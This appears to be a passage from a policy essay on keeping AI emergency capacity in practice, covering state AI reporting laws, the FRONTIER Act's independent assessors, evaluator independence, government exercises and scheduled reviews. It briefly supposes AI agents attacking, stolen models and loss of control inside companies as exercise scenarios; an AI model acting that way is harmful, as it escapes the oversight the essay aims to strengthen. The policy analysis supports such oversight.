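Nigeria's polio staff could trace Ebola contacts because they did similar work every week. AI evaluators would stay in practice if the law gave them a steady flow of models to test, reports to read and incidents to investigate.

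State laws are beginning to create such work. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York will allow only 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States* (2026).

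Reading reports is useful practice only if it resembles what evaluators would do in an emergency. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with models that a company had not released, so evaluators need practice checking what happens inside companies. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring this. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the bill's requirement that the largest developers hire licensed organisations to assess their risks continuously, including risks from models used only internally. Lau and colleagues report that the bill's new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

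The newsletter objects that if only a few organisations qualify, they will become gatekeepers, as in a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months to get. The bill tries to prevent this by having government auditors study the market for assessors every year. A shortage seems likely at first because few people outside the companies know how to do the work, which is a reason to begin training assessors early, when a delay would do less harm.

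Assessors who depend on developers for income may also go easy on them. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although companies let it use their models for free. But its study of Anthropic showed that refusing payment is not enough, since Anthropic could still decide what the public saw. A law could give evaluators the right to share unredacted findings with a government body.

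The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York is also setting up a university centre to evaluate advanced models, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. One-off money can build a centre, but California's mobile hospitals show the risk of having no commitment to pay for upkeep. The centre will review companies' safety plans with the state's new office, so it will at least have a regular user.

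### Exercises whose lessons have owners

Britain never made anyone responsible for the lessons of Exercise Alice, whereas Nigeria's Ebola centre gave every task a named owner and a deadline.

An AI exercise could begin with a company telling the government that its models now do most of its research. Officials would have to decide whom to tell, whether they could order a pause, and what to do if another company refused to stop. Later exercises could involve a stolen model or an attack by AI agents. Varying the scenario matters more for AI than for influenza, because nobody knows what form an AI emergency would take. The organisers should also shorten the time for decisions, because officials who practise at their normal pace won't learn what happens when they have only 20 minutes to decide.

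Exercises are fairly cheap. Exercise Cygnus involved about 950 people for three days, or about 2,850 working days. At an assumed £400 a day, that comes to about £1.1 million, plus the cost of planning. Acting on the lessons would cost much more, which is one reason governments fail to do it.

No American law seems to require regular exercises for an AI emergency. The closest arrangement is the new AI caucus in the House of Representatives. It would learn from real incidents, but members of Congress can't order an agency to fix what they find.

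Ministers can easily undermine exercises by postponing them, choosing an easy scenario or keeping the report secret. A law could set a maximum interval between exercises and require the report to be published within three months, as Hallett recommended for Britain. Responsibility for acting on each lesson should belong to a post rather than a person, so that the next holder inherits it, and auditors should report on lessons that haven't been acted on. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of a government's weaknesses would help an attacker.

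### Reviews that can shrink or redirect the work

A body with protected money and a minimum staff could outlive its purpose. Scheduled reviews can guard against this if they can lead to cuts as well as growth. The Dutch review their flood strategy every six years, but that would be too slow for AI, where one group's forecasts shifted by several years and then shifted back, all in less than two years. A review every two years would suit AI better, with an extra one if evaluators find that AI has reached an agreed trigger.

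The criteria should be public before the review begins. If AI's contribution to AI research had stopped growing across two reviews, for example, the body could end its round-the-clock emergency cover but keep its core staff and exercises. If the main danger had shifted from misuse by criminals to loss of control inside companies, it could move staff to work on the latter. Funding should continue until the legislature votes on the findings.

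A review every two years would take only a few people's time, but it would give opponents a date to organise around. Companies would know when to lobby, and a government could appoint reviewers who shared its view. Reviewers would also rely on evidence that companies control, so a right to unredacted data matters here too.

Some American proposals already include reviews, but of narrower questions. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes the June draft's three-year limit on overriding state laws, which would have made Congress reconsider only that override. California makes large developers update their own safety plans every year. The FRONTIER Act's yearly study would examine whether there are enough independent assessors. Congress could also have the same auditors judge whether the danger itself has grown, shrunk or changed.
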